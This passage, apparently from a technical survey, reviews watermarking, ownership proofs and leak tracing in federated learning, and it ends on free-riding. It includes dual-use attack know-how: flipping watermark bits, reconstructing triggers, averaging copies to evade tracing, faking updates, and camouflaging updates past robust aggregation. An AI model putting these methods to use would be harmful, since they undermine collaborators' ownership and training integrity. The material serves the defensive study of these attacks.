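$L_{D_k}$ is the ordinary training loss on the participant's data. $L_{T_k}$ penalises wrong answers on the participant's private trigger set, and $L_{B_k,\theta_k}$ embeds a private string of bits in the weights. The factors $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ set the strength of the two marks, and a participant can omit either mark by setting its factor to zero. The triggers are ordinary pictures with small, calculated changes (*adversarial examples*), so there is no fixed patch for an attacker to find.

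The bits go into the scale factors of the model's normalisation layers, of which there is one per channel. As in Uchida and colleagues' method, a secret matrix turns these factors into $N$ numbers $b_j$, whose signs should match the target bits $t_j = \pm 1$:

$$L_{B_k,\theta_k} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max(\mu - b_j t_j,\ 0)$$

A term drops to zero once $b_j$ has the right sign and a size of at least $\mu$, so the loss contributes no gradient for bits that already meet this margin.

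Every bit puts a condition on the same scale factors, so the space runs out. Suppose $K$ participants each embed $N$ bits in $M$ channels. If $KN \le M$, some setting of the weights gets every bit right (as long as the secret matrices don't contradict each other). Beyond that point, Li and colleagues prove that some setting gets at least this share right:

$$\eta \ge \frac{KN+M}{2KN}$$

This amounts to $M$ correct bits plus half of the rest, as expected from chance. If ten participants embed 100 bits each in 600 channels, at least 80% of the bits can be correct. In the image classifier AlexNet, which has 896 usable channels, ten participants can each embed 89 bits without errors. A hundred participants can embed only eight each, and about one in 256 unrelated models would match all eight by chance.

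The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. *RobWE* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested FedIPR with ten participants on a network with just 128 channels. When each participant embeds 50 bits, the formula gives 62.8% of bits correct, and the measured rates ranged from 58% to 78%. At 58%, a participant's mark has 29 of its 50 bits right, and about one unrelated model in six would match at least that many.

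### Colliding triggers and flipped bits

Trigger sets can clash too. If B gives a white square the label 7 and C gives the same square the label 2, each one's training undoes the other's, and the model may learn neither mark, as Luo and Chow (2024) warn in *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning*. This can easily happen by accident. Suppose ten participants each pick one of 50 simple patches and one of ten labels at random. There is a 62% chance that at least two of them pick the same patch, and two participants with the same patch will have different labels nine times out of ten. FedIPR's adversarial examples should make accidental clashes rarer, but a dishonest participant that has reconstructed B's trigger could still cause a clash on purpose.

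Xu and colleagues describe an attack on ownership marks in a model's weights. Malicious participants flip some of the bits they are supposed to embed, which corrupts the mark in the finished model. In a test on FedIPR, 20% or 40% of the participants were malicious, and each tampered with 10% of the bits. As the malicious share grew, the tampered marks became easier to detect than the honest ones, so the malicious participants had better evidence of ownership than the honest participants.

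This result is strange because most of the participants were honest. Suppose everyone embeds the same 100-bit mark, except that 40% of the participants flip the same ten bits. For those ten bits, 60% of the participants train the model toward the correct value and 40% toward the opposite one. The net effect is only a fifth as strong as usual, but it still favors the correct value. Xu and colleagues blame the outcome on FedIPR embedding everyone's marks in the same part of the model, where the marks interfere with one another. Their network also had very few channels for so many bits, so I expect the attack to do less damage in a larger one.

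### Repairs that depend on the server

RobWE is a design for *personalised* federated learning, in which participants train most of the model together but each keeps a private final part, the *head*. Each participant embeds a private mark in its head and never uploads the head, so no other mark can disturb it. The detection rate was between 98% and 100% for marks of 50 to 150 bits. But because B never uploads its head, A's copy doesn't contain B's private mark, and the mark can't show that B helped to train that copy.

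RobWE embeds ownership watermarks in the shared part of the model. The server splits one long watermark into slices that don't overlap, then gives each participant a different slice and a different place to embed it. No participant knows another's slice.

The server also checks each slice before it averages the models. A slice usually gets clearer each time a participant embeds it, so the server compares it only with past slices that had gone through the same number of embeddings. If the server has $n$ such records, with mean $\mu_n$ and standard deviation $\sigma_n$, it accepts participant $i$ when

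$$\text{acc}_i > \mu_n - Z\,\frac{\sigma_n}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\text{acc}_i$ is the share of correct bits and $Z$ sets how strict the test is. Once the server has caught enough cheats, it switches to their records and accepts only participants that score better than the cheats do. In tests with 100 participants, of whom 20% or 40% flipped 10% or 30% of their bits, the server caught at least 90% of the cheats and wrongly flagged at most 5% of the honest participants.

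The check requires an honest server that can see every participant's model, which rules out secure aggregation. The server also knows every slice, so it could remove any of them.

In Luo and Chow's Sanitizer, the server does even more work, searching for whatever triggers participants choose to embed. It trains a copy of each submitted model to fail on ordinary images and notes which units change the most, because these tend to be the ones that respond to the trigger. It then reconstructs the trigger from this small part of the network, spreading the search over many rounds to save time.

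After training, the server changes the final model so that the triggers work only on artificial images, such as a plain coloured background with the participant's name on it, and not on natural ones. B's and C's white squares no longer clash, because each works only on its owner's background. This also stops participants from misusing their triggers, for example to make a model misread a stop sign. Luo and Chow report near-perfect verification, with 85% less GPU memory than a full search in every round would need.

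Sanitizer is a form of trigger inversion, and its success suggests that a participant's trigger is fairly easy to reconstruct from that participant's model. Participants don't normally see each other's models, but under FedAsync, A can sometimes calculate B's model from two versions of the global model and could then try to reconstruct B's trigger the same way.

### A picture as the mark

*FLClear* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) doesn't rely on a trusted server, and its mark is meant to be one that a judge can recognise by eye. Each participant picks a picture, such as a logo, and a secret key with one number per class. The participant then trains the model so that running the network backwards, from class scores to image, turns the key into the picture. A layer that normally computes $y = xW^T + b$ computes $y = (x-b)W$ in reverse. The training also makes other keys produce different pictures,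 which hinders anyone searching for a forged key.

Gu and colleagues score the recovered picture by its structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. With 10 to 50 participants, the score stayed above 0.9 on most datasets, but on CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.91 to 0.88. The pictures survived pruning of up to 60% of the weights but not 80%. They also report that no forgery succeeded.

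The paper's tests are more relevant to an outsider than to A. An attacker that tried to overwrite the marks got only a blurred version of its own picture. The paper attributes this to the attacker lacking some normalisation statistics that each participant stores privately. A is a participant, so it has the statistics for its own picture. It only needs to blur B's and C's pictures while it keeps training on its own picture, and none of the five attacks in the paper tested this. Keys may also be too short in models with few classes. A classifier that separates healthy from diseased tissue has two classes, so each participant's key would be only two numbers.

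### When two participants claim the same model

White-box marks are easy to forge if the claimant can choose the secret matrix after the model is trained. Each row of the matrix produces one bit, and a random row produces the desired bit about half the time. A can therefore extract any 256-bit message from B's model after trying about 512 random rows, without changing any weights.

The usual remedy is to tie the mark to evidence outside the weights. According to Luo and Chow, FedSOV does this by adding digital signatures to FedIPR, and FedZKP uses zero-knowledge proofs.

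In a signature scheme, each participant has a private key, which only its holder can use to sign messages, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check those signatures. Suppose the rules require a claimant to calculate both the bits and the matrix from its public key, using a function that nobody can reverse. A then can't try out rows one at a time. It would have to generate whole new keys until one matched, which would take about $2^{256}$ keys for 256 exact bits. B can prove that its public key is its own by signing a message that the court picks.

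A *zero-knowledge proof* lets B convince the court that it knows the secret behind a mark without revealing it. B might need the mark again, and once its triggers are public, anyone with a copy of the model can train it to forget them. In *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2022) also build trigger sets that an attacker can't forge, for a setting where the server handles only encrypted updates.

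These methods defeat invented marks, but A's mark is genuine, because A took part in the training and holds its key. If both marks are still in the model, the signatures show two contributors, and A's claim to be the sole owner fails. If A has removed B's mark, B can still sign messages and prove that it knows a secret, but nothing in the model matches that secret any more.

Dated records can help somewhat. *WAFFLE* suggests registering marks in a time-stamped public record before training starts, along with private details such as the model's architecture. If A, B and C registered all three marks in a single entry, A couldn't rely on its own mark without pointing to an entry that also names B and C. Otherwise, it would have to embed a new mark, which would have a later date. B would still need another way to show that A is selling the model they trained together.

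Xu and colleagues also object that the server in FedSOV and FedZKP gives all participants a shared mark to embed, so dishonest ones can damage it during training by flipping bits. If the mark is damaged this way, a signature can't repair it.

### A mark that no participant can check alone

In *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking*, Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas (2026) replace the separate marks with one that belongs to the whole group. Its key $\tau$ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, and training nudges the weights in the direction of $\tau$. Any $t$ of the $K$ participants can check for the mark together, but a smaller group can't reconstruct the key. Their example is five hospitals with $t=3$.

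They split the key with a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose any two of three participants should be able to recover a secret number. A dealer draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and gives each participant one point on the line. Two points determine the line, but a single point reveals nothing about where it crosses the axis. (For larger $t$, the dealer uses a curve of degree $t-1$.) If the secret is 5 and the line is $5+2x$, then A, B and C get the shares 7, 9 and 11, and a weighted sum of these gives back the secret:

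$$\tau = \sum_i \lambda_i s_i = 3\cdot 7 - 3\cdot 9 + 1\cdot 11 = 5$$

The $s_i$ are the shares, and the weights $\lambda_i$ are public and depend only on who takes part. The dealer does this for every number in the key and then deletes the key. Participants who don't trust any dealer can instead run a longer protocol among themselves.

In each round, every participant adds its weighted share $\lambda_i s_i$, suitably scaled, to its model. Secure aggregation hides the individual contributions, which add up to $\tau$. Since all participants contribute to the same mark, it doesn't fade as the group grows. When each participant embedded its own key instead, the marks became undetectable with 16 or more participants. The shared mark was still detectable with 128 participants, the most Bakr and colleagues tested, even though they embedded it at a quarter of the strength.

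To check a suspect model with weights $\theta_s$, the participants measure how closely those weights line up with $\tau$. They never have to reassemble the key, because each can multiply the weights by its own share and report a single number:

$$\langle \theta_s, \tau\rangle = \sum_i \lambda_i \langle \theta_s, s_i\rangle, \qquad z = \frac{\cos(\theta_s,\tau)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cosine for unmarked models. The test requires $z \ge 4$, which an unrelated model reaches about once in 31,000 tries. On CIFAR-10, a cosine of 0.04 is enough, so the mark can be very faint. At the recommended strength, the mark lowered accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

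The mark survived pruning of up to 90% of the weights, rounding to 4 bits, and fine-tuning with up to 20% of the training data. Bakr and colleagues also gave an attacker every intermediate version of the model, so that it could estimate the direction of $\tau$ and train against it. This worked better than ordinary fine-tuning, but the attacker couldn't erase the mark without a large loss of accuracy. Bakr and colleagues don't prove that a better estimate is impossible. Only distillation, a kind of extraction attack, removed the mark reliably.

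I think the 20% limit matters a lot for small groups. Five equal hospitals hold 20% of the data each, and with $t=3$ the design should withstand any two of them colluding, with 40% of the data between them. In a federation of three equal hospitals, A alone has a third. Distillation also gets easier with more data.

The design doesn't cover participants that cheat during training. If A contributes nothing instead of its 21, the sum in the example comes to −16, and secure aggregation hides who spoiled it. B also can't test a suspect model alone, so if C sides with A, B has no usable evidence. Even a successful test shows only that the model came from the group, not what B contributed.

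### Marks that must survive robust aggregation

*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) studies participants that fine-tune a language model together and mark it as theirs, while the server tries to remove the marks during training. A participant marks the model by having a language model write training text with a secret bias, which requires neither triggers nor wrong labels. In KGW+, one of the methods tested, a secret key and the preceding words select a quarter of the vocabulary, and the generator favours words from that quarter. A model that trains on this text picks up a slight preference for the same words. The participant can later query a suspect model and calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a preference at least this strong in a model that never trained on the text.

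This works very well if the server simply averages the updates. With two of 30 participants marking their data, KGW+ had p-values of $2.4\times10^{-6}$ or lower in all six combinations of three models and two datasets. But a malicious server can switch to robust aggregation, which looks responsible because it is the standard defence against sabotage. One such rule, RandEigen, compares the updates along random directions and discards outliers. Marked updates stand out in this comparison, and under RandEigen the p-values for KGW+ rose to between 0.39 and 0.84, too high to count as evidence.

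Their answer, CamoMark, makes marked updates look ordinary. The participant doesn't change the text. It adjusts the *embeddings* $E$, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model, to minimise

$$\lVert g(E) - g_{\text{ref}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\big(1-\cos(E, E_0)\big)$$

where $g(E)$ is the gradient that the marked text produces, $g_{\text{ref}}$ is a typical gradient from unmarked data, and $E_0$ holds the original embeddings. The first term hides the mark from the server, and the second keeps it from disappearing altogether. The participant can't see anyone else's updates, so it estimates $g_{\text{ref}}$ with a second model that it trains on its own unmarked data.

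The signal in each round is faint, but it builds up over 150 to 300 rounds. By the end, CamoMark's p-values ranged from 0.004 to 0.046 across all six combinations. I wouldn't want to accuse anyone on that basis, because with a cutoff of 0.05 the test would wrongly implicate one unrelated model in 20. When the two participants pooled their keys, the p-values fell to between $5\times10^{-7}$ and 0.004, and they stayed below 0.05 after every attempt to remove the mark by further fine-tuning, pruning or distillation. Without pooling, several of these attempts succeeded, mostly on Pythia, the smallest of the three models.

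Huang and colleagues describe the effect on model quality as minor, and in most cases it was. However, the Qwen model fine-tuned on instructions scored 27.9% on a multiple-choice benchmark, compared with 34.9% after plain averaging without marks. Guessing would give about 25%. A saboteur could presumably use the same camouflage to get a harmful update past the server.

### Copies taken midway through training

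A participant can leave with any version of the model it has downloaded, so marking only the final model isn't enough. The threat model in *FedOT* (2026), which deals with jointly trained image generators, includes malicious participants who may store and redistribute intermediate models.

With *WAFFLE*, the owner could prove ownership after about ten rounds on average, before the model performed well, and the server renewed the mark in every later version. If the server embedded the mark only at the end, a thief could take the version from one round earlier, which would be unmarked and nearly as accurate. Sanitizer may have this weakness because it prunes the submitted models during training and trains the final model on the relocated triggers only afterwards. A participant that leaves early may therefore get a copy with weak marks or none.

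Other marks build up gradually. FLClear's pictures took about 100 rounds to settle at a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 on the harder datasets. The threshold mark grows slightly in each round with at least $t$ participants, and CamoMark's p-values also improve over time. An early thief therefore gets a weaker model with a weaker mark, and the owners are safe only if the mark becomes detectable before the model is worth stealing.

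### Trigger inversion and asynchronous updates

Researchers tested all six designs in the table against fine-tuning and pruning, but only WAFFLE's listed tests include trigger inversion:

| Design | Who embeds the mark | Who can check it | Attacks in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WAFFLE* | The server | The model's owner | Trigger inversion, fine-tuning, pruning, evading the test queries |
| FedIPR (Li and colleagues) | Each participant | That participant | Fine-tuning, pruning |
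| RobWE (Xu and colleagues) | Each participant, using slices from the server | The participant (private mark) or the server (slices) | Fine-tuning, pruning, bit-flipping |
| FLClear (Gu and colleagues) | Each participant | That participant, with access to the weights | Fine-tuning, pruning, rounding, overwriting, forgery |
| Threshold mark (Bakr and colleagues) | All participants together | Any $t$ of them, with access to the weights | Fine-tuning, pruning, rounding, distillation, estimating the key |
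| CamoMark (Huang and colleagues) | Each participant | That participant, through queries | Robust aggregation, fine-tuning, pruning, distillation |

Among the untested designs, inversion is mainly a concern for FedIPR's trigger sets, because the other marks in the table have no trigger images to reconstruct. FedIPR's trigger sets are therefore the natural next target for MODA or Neural Dehydration.

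All six designs and Sanitizer work in synchronous rounds. We can only infer how well they would work with asynchronous updates, and that seems to vary a lot from one design to another.

*WAFFLE* should carry over to asynchronous training, but it would need more computation. Its server retrained the mark once for every ten models it received. Under FedAsync, the server would have to retrain it after each arrival, which could raise the extra computation from 3% to as much as 30%. The increase may be smaller, because one arrival should disturb the mark less than ten do. RobWE's tamper check might carry over quite easily, because it compares a slice with past records and doesn't need several updates at once.

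The threshold mark would be very difficult to use in asynchronous training because a participant needs to know who else is contributing before it can weight its share. If B is absent but A and C use the weights for three participants, their contributions add up to $21+11=32$ instead of 5. (The right weights for A and C alone are 1.5 and −0.5.) In FedBuff, nobody knows in advance whose updates will end up in the same buffer, and FedAsync merges each update alone, so the shares are never added together under secure aggregation. Participants could agree on fixed groups beforehand, but then the fast ones would have to wait for the slow ones again.

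Asynchrony can both help and hurt CamoMark. Under FedAsync, the server has no batch of updates to compare, so it can't use RandEigen to filter out the marks. If the server buffers updates, it can use RandEigen, and the participant would need to keep its second model up to date with the global one. When Huang and colleagues left out this second model, the marked updates got past the server less and less often after about round 50, and the mark could not be detected at the end. A slow participant's second model would often be out of date, which might cause a milder version of the same problem.

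Private marks like FedIPR's would probably be stronger for fast participants. In the ten-minute example with A, B and C, C's single stale update carries about a tenth of the total weight, while A's three updates carry more than half. Between C's uploads, the others' training also wears C's mark away, much as ordinary training wore away the mark that WAFFLE's server embedded only once. C could therefore have the weakest proof that it took part, even if its data were the most valuable of the three.

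## How can a leaked model be traced to the participant who leaked it?

A mark that is the same in every copy can't identify a leaker. If A, B and C all download a global model with *WAFFLE*'s mark, a copy sold by any of them will pass the same ownership test. Private marks such as FedIPR's have much the same problem, because aggregation puts all of them into the model everyone receives.

*Traitor tracing* gives each participant a distinguishable copy of the model. The server keeps an unmarked global model. Before each download, it copies that model, trains a mark unique to the recipient into the copy, and records who received which mark. When a suspicious model appears, the server tests it for every recorded mark and accuses the participant whose mark matches best. The server has to do the marking because a participant who plans to leak the model could skip it.

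### Individual marks in the weights

Shao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *FedTracker*, combine two marks. A shared trigger set shows that a model came from the group, and a separate string of 128 bits in each copy's weights identifies the recipient. As in FedIPR, a secret matrix yields numbers $b_{ij}$ whose signs should match participant $i$'s bits $f_{ij}=\pm1$. The server then gives each participant a score:

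$$S_i = \sum_j \min(\delta,\; b_{ij} f_{ij})$$

A number with the right sign adds at most $\delta$ to the score, and one with the wrong sign subtracts its absolute value. If two participants each match 100 of 128 bits, counting matching bits can't separate them, but this score almost always can.

Shao and colleagues tested FedTracker with 10, 20, 30 and 50 participants and identified the right one every time, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning*, later ran it with ten participants on CIFAR-10 and traced only 60% of the copies, or 50% when the participants' data differed. Both groups used AlexNet, so implementation details may explain the discrepancy. Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to aggregation. Participants train marked copies and send them back, so the average blends everyone's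 marks, and the server makes the next set of copies from that average.

FedTracker's individual marks also require access to the suspect model's weights, which a seller will rarely provide. Triggers can be tested without the weights, but one participant's copy can easily respond to another's trigger. In *Who Leaked the Model?*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023) gave 100 participants different triggers on CIFAR-10, and at least 87% of the participants had a copy that also passed another participant's test. With only ten labels, many participants have to share one, and a copy trained to output "7" for one patch of noise often outputs "7" for another.

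Decodable Unique Watermarking gives every participant its own label. The server temporarily replaces the model's last layer with a secret *decoder* that has at least one output per participant. It hides a participant's key in 500 unrelated images, trains the rest of the network until the decoder returns that key, and then restores the original last layer before sending the copy. In a test with 100 participants and a single round of marking, the server traced every copy with the decoder and only 6% without it.

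On digit recognition, Yu and colleagues traced every copy with 40, 400 and 600 participants, although the share of triggers that worked fell from 99% to 73%. The tester has to swap the decoder into the suspect model, although Yu and colleagues describe the check as needing no access to the parameters. A seller who only answers queries won't allow the swap, so for such cases they suggest adding a shared trigger set, which again shows only where the model came from.

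### Keeping the marks out of the average

TraMark, the design by Xu and colleagues, works through queries alone and prevents the marks from mixing. The server sets aside a small part of the network for marking and averages only the rest:

$$\tilde\theta_i = \theta_i + M_m \odot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Delta_k + M_w \odot \Delta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is participant $i$'s previous copy, $\Delta_k$ is the change that participant $k$ sends back, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The mask $M_w$ is 1 for weights in the marking region and 0 elsewhere, and $M_m$ is the reverse. Weights outside the region change by the average of all the updates, while weights inside it change only by participant $i$'s own update. The server then trains the mark into the region. By default, the region holds the 1% of weights closest to zero, because these matter least for the main task.

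In tests with ten participants, the triggers were handwritten digits, unrelated to the main tasks of recognising clothing, animals or other objects. One participant's copy might learn to recognise fours and another's sevens. Across four datasets, the server traced 99.58% of copies on average, compared with 87.5% for FedTracker, and accuracy was 0.54 points lower than in unmarked training. The server also traced every copy in tests with 50 and 100 participants, where the triggers were artificial patterns.

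TraMark's server starts marking only halfway through training, so copies that participants took earlier have no mark. The method also risks false accusations. Xu and colleagues put the rate at one over the number of labels, or 10% for a model with ten labels. But if ten participants use all ten labels, the published test always identifies someone, because it picks whichever digit the model recognises best. A tester should also require a strong match.

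*EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. The server trains one word's embedding to trigger a secret response, then copies that embedding onto a different word for each participant. This takes only one training session, regardless of the number of participants. The paper reports verification rates near 100%, but it assumes that leakers don't work together.

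That assumption matters because if A and B compare their copies as received, they should find differences only at the few words that carry their marks. A could then replace the embeddings of its own trigger words with B's unmarked ones, which would remove A's individual mark. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in TraMark, where the weights that differ between two copies reveal the marking region.

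### What happens when two participants average their copies

*Collusion* doesn't require finding the marks at all. Suppose that the server marks a copy by adding 2 to one weight, and chooses a different weight for each participant:

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A's copy | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| B's copy | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| C's copy | 10 | 10 | 12 |
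| Average of A's and B's copies | 11 | 11 | 10 |

A server that looks for a full shift of 2 finds nothing, but it can do better by comparing directions. The averaged copy differs from the clean model by $(1,1,0)$, whose cosine is 0.71 with A's mark $(2,0,0)$, 0.71 with B's, and 0 with C's. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024), in *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, use marks at right angles to each other for this reason. If $c$ participants average their copies, the expected cosine is $1/\sqrt{c}$ for each of them and 0 for an innocent participant. With six colluders, it would still be about 0.41 for each.

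Marks in the model's answers are more fragile, because a trigger works only while the secret label has the highest score. Suppose A's copy gives A's secret label 9 points and another label 5, while B's copy gives them 0 and 5. If averaging the weights also averaged the scores, the secret label would get 4.5 points and lose to the other label's 5. Real networks are less predictable, and the merged model may give an answer that neither copy gave.

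In an experiment with 20 participants on CIFAR-10, Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026, *BlackCATT*) found that averaging two participants' copies of the model damaged ordinary trigger marks more than any other change they tested. The merged model still performed its task well. The attack requires no training data and hardly any computation, and a dishonest party who can register as two participants doesn't need an accomplice.

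An alternative is to make merged copies useless, as *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes for finished image generators. But federated learning needs participants' models to be compatible enough to combine, so a defence that breaks averaging would also break training.

### Codes that survive averaging

BlackCATT builds on *Tardos codes*, which tolerate some mixing. All participants share one set of triggers, but each copy gives its own random sequence of answers to them. When the suspect model answers a trigger with label $y$, which the server assigns with probability $p$, each participant's suspicion score changes by

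$$+\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \;\text{ if the participant's label is } y, \qquad -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

With $p=0.1$, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts $1/3$, so an innocent participant's score averages zero. Suppose A and B merge their copies, which have different labels for every trigger, and the merged model gives A's label for half of the triggers and B's for the other half. After 100 triggers, each has $50\times3-50/3\approx133$ points. For ten classes and a false-accusation rate of at most one in a million, BlackCATT's formula gives a threshold of about 116, so the server could accuse both.

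Tracing a merged model to a colluder depends on the *marking assumption*, that the model outputs a label belonging to one of the colluders. Ordinary training often violates this assumption. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, in *Collusion-resistant Black-box Watermarking in Federated Learning through Weight Relevance Analysis*, describe copies that had memorised every trigger but could not be traced after averaging, because a small, weak set of neurons carried the watermark.

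BlackCATT therefore has the server rehearse the attack. When it marks copy $j$, it also averages that copy with those of five other participants, one at a time, and trains on

$$L_j = \text{CE}(W_j,\theta_j) + \lambda \sum_{m} \min\Big(\text{CE}\big(W_j,\tfrac{\theta_j+\theta_m}{2}\big),\; \text{CE}\big(W_m,\tfrac{\theta_j+\theta_m}{2}\big)\Big)$$

$W_j$ is the trigger set with participant $j$'s labels, and CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives the intended labels. With the minimum, the averaged model can give either participant's labels, since either set identifies a colluder. The server also adjusts the trigger images so that smaller differences between copies are enough to trace a leak.

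Most of the experiments had 20 participants, with some runs at 40 and 60, and coalitions of up to five. The table gives the share of coalitions from which the server failed to identify anybody, using its final version of the triggers:

| Network and dataset | Round of the stolen copies | Accuracy | Missed, two colluders | Missed, five colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.5% | 100% | 100% |
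| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 87.5% | 20% | 94% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 1,500 | 87.6% | 0% | 54% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 250 | 68.9% | 72% | 100% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 500 | 69.4% | 0% | 39% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 1,500 | 70.2% | 0% | 0% |

In both settings, the server catches two colluders who wait until the end of training. But on CIFAR-10 they could escape by stealing their copies at round 250, which would be only 1.1 points less accurate. Keeping old triggers helps somewhat. With the triggers from round 250, the server missed 63% of the pairs who stole at that round on CIFAR-10 and 8% on CIFAR-100. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues argue that even a 50% chance of getting caught is a sufficient deterrent, which seems plausible for hospitals that value their reputation but less so for a party using a false identity.

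Larger models may be able to hold stronger codes. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), which doesn't involve federated learning, reports near-perfect detection of three colluders when each copy holds about 500 secret responses. BlackCATT's tests cover only image classifiers and participants with similar data.

### Marks in generated images

An image generator's mark can appear in every picture it produces, so an investigator needs only some of the pictures. *FedOT* does this for latent diffusion models, in which a network called the U-Net composes the image in a compressed form and a decoder turns the result into pixels. Before training starts, the server hides 48 bits in each participant's decoder. The first 16 are the same for all participants and identify the group, and the other 32 identify the participant.

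Participants train and return only the U-Net, so the server never averages the marked decoders, and the marks can't mix. The obvious attack is to replace the decoder with a clean public one. To prevent this, the server first changes the compressed form of the pictures that the U-Net and decoder both use. In the preferred version, it retrains the encoder to represent each picture as its photographic negative, and retrains the decoder to reverse this. The U-Net then learns to work with the changed form, so a public decoder produces badly distorted pictures.

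Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image quality, and lower is better. With the protection, replacing the decoder raised FID from 20.4 to 40.5, much worse than the 23.0 of the public model before any joint training. Without the protection, the same replacement would have raised FID only from 16.7 to 17.1. The protection also worsens image quality for honest participants, whose FID is 20.4 instead of 16.7.

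The number of participants made little difference to the preferred version:

| Participants | FID | Bits recovered correctly | Images in which the test detected the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.4 | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 20.5 | 91.4% | 94.7% |
| 20 | 20.2 | 91.0% | 94.1% |

These figures measure how well the mark survives, not how often the server identifies the right participant. Still, 91% of 32 bits is about 29, and a random string would match at least that many only about once in 780,000 tries, so confusing two of 20 participants should be very rare. Collusion is a more serious concern. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* found that merging marked generators can produce a mark that doesn't reliably match any of the colluders, and FedOT's decoders may well have the same weakness.

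### Tracing without rounds

All of these experiments used synchronous rounds, so the following points about asynchronous training are inferred rather than tested. Asynchronous training suits the marking step because the server already sends out copies one at a time. The model versions may also help identify the leaker. In the ten-minute example, only one participant downloaded each version after version 0. A server that logs its versions could compare a leaked copy with them and find, for example, that it is closest to version 3, which only A had. This would fail if A trained the copy much further before leaking it.

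Tracing is difficult because participants' updates carry their marks back into the global model. Suppose every outgoing copy carries its recipient's mark at strength 1, and FedAsync's mixing weight is always 0.5. A's upload at minute 3 leaves A's mark in version 1 at strength 0.5. B's upload at minute 4 halves that to 0.25 and adds B's mark at 0.5. By the time C downloads version 6, C's copy contains A's mark at 0.36 and B's at 0.22, as well as C's own mark. If C weakens its own mark before leaking the copy, A could become the best match even though A is innocent.

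The server can reduce this by merging only the change a participant made. It subtracts the marked copy it sent from the model it gets back, which cancels any part of the mark that training did not change. FedBuff's participants already send differences, and BlackCATT also works this way. The server has to store each outgoing copy until the corresponding update arrives, however late that is.

Subtraction probably isn't enough for marks in the model's answers. In synchronous experiments by Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 100 participants sent only gradients, but the updates still interfered badly with these trigger marks because each gradient came from training on a marked copy. Marks in the weights were hardly affected. A stale update might interfere more, because it comes from training on a copy with a mark that the server may have changed since.

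FedOT should work asynchronously with almost no changes because its decoders never return to the server. TraMark's masked merging also works with one update at a time, but TraMark can't use secure aggregation because the server has to see each participant's update. BlackCATT would be much harder to adapt. Its server updates every participant's copy in each round, and under FedAsync it would have to do this every time an update arrives. BlackCATT also simulates merging copies from the same round, whereas A and B might merge a copy of version 5 with one of version 4.

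### The limits of an accusation

Tracing a leak depends on what the investigator can examine. To identify the leaker, FedTracker needs the model's weights, TraMark and BlackCATT need its answers to queries, and FedOT needs images it generated. If a buyer uses the model privately, the investigator may have nothing to test. Trigger marks are also vulnerable to the inversion and unlearning attacks that threaten ownership marks, which a leaker could use to remove its own mark.

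Even a perfect match shows only whose copy leaked. The evidence would be the same whether B sold the model, a thief stole it from B's computers, or a dishonest server leaked B's marked copy to frame B. EmbTracker derives each participant's trigger from that participant's digital signature, but this proves only that the trigger belongs to B. The server also knows the trigger and makes the marked copy itself, so it can still frame B at any time.

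## How can a participant obtain the model without contributing to it?

A participant can download the global model, skip the training, and send back made-up numbers that look like an update. This *free-rider* receives the same model as everyone else. Its fake updates usually slow the others down without ruining the result, so it still gets the good model it wants.

Lin, Du and Liu (2019) introduced the problem in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*. They suggest that free-riders may lack suitable data, worry about the privacy of their data, or want to save computing power. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) calls those with nothing to contribute "anonymous" free-riders and those who withhold their data "selfish" ones. Free-riding is most tempting in fields such as medicine, where data is scarce and the owners might otherwise sell only query access to the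 model.

### Ways to fake an update

A free-rider could train on some unrelated dataset, but Lin and colleagues expect the server to notice this by testing the result on held-out data. The safer materials are the global models that the server has already sent. Suppose one weight of the global model was 10 in the last round and is 8 now:

| Fake | What the free-rider returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
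| Plain copy | The model it received | 8 |
| Disguised copy | The model it received, plus random noise | 8.1 |
| Replayed change | The model it received, plus the last change in the global model | 6 |
| Noisy replay | The same, plus random noise | 5.9 |

Replaying the last change in the global model disguises a free-rider well because that change is the average of everyone's previous updates, so it points in roughly the same direction as honest updates. The added noise keeps two free-riders who replay the same change from sending identical updates. A participant that trains only occasionally can also resubmit its own earlier work, as the "lazy nodes" in *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) do.

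### Why the joint model still converges

Suppose A, B and C count equally in FedAvg, and C returns a plain copy. A and B are training towards the same target $w^*$, and each halves its distance to the target in a round. The new global model is the average of their two models and the old one:

$$w_{t+1}-w^* = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}+1\right)(w_t-w^*) = \frac{2}{3}\,(w_t-w^*)$$

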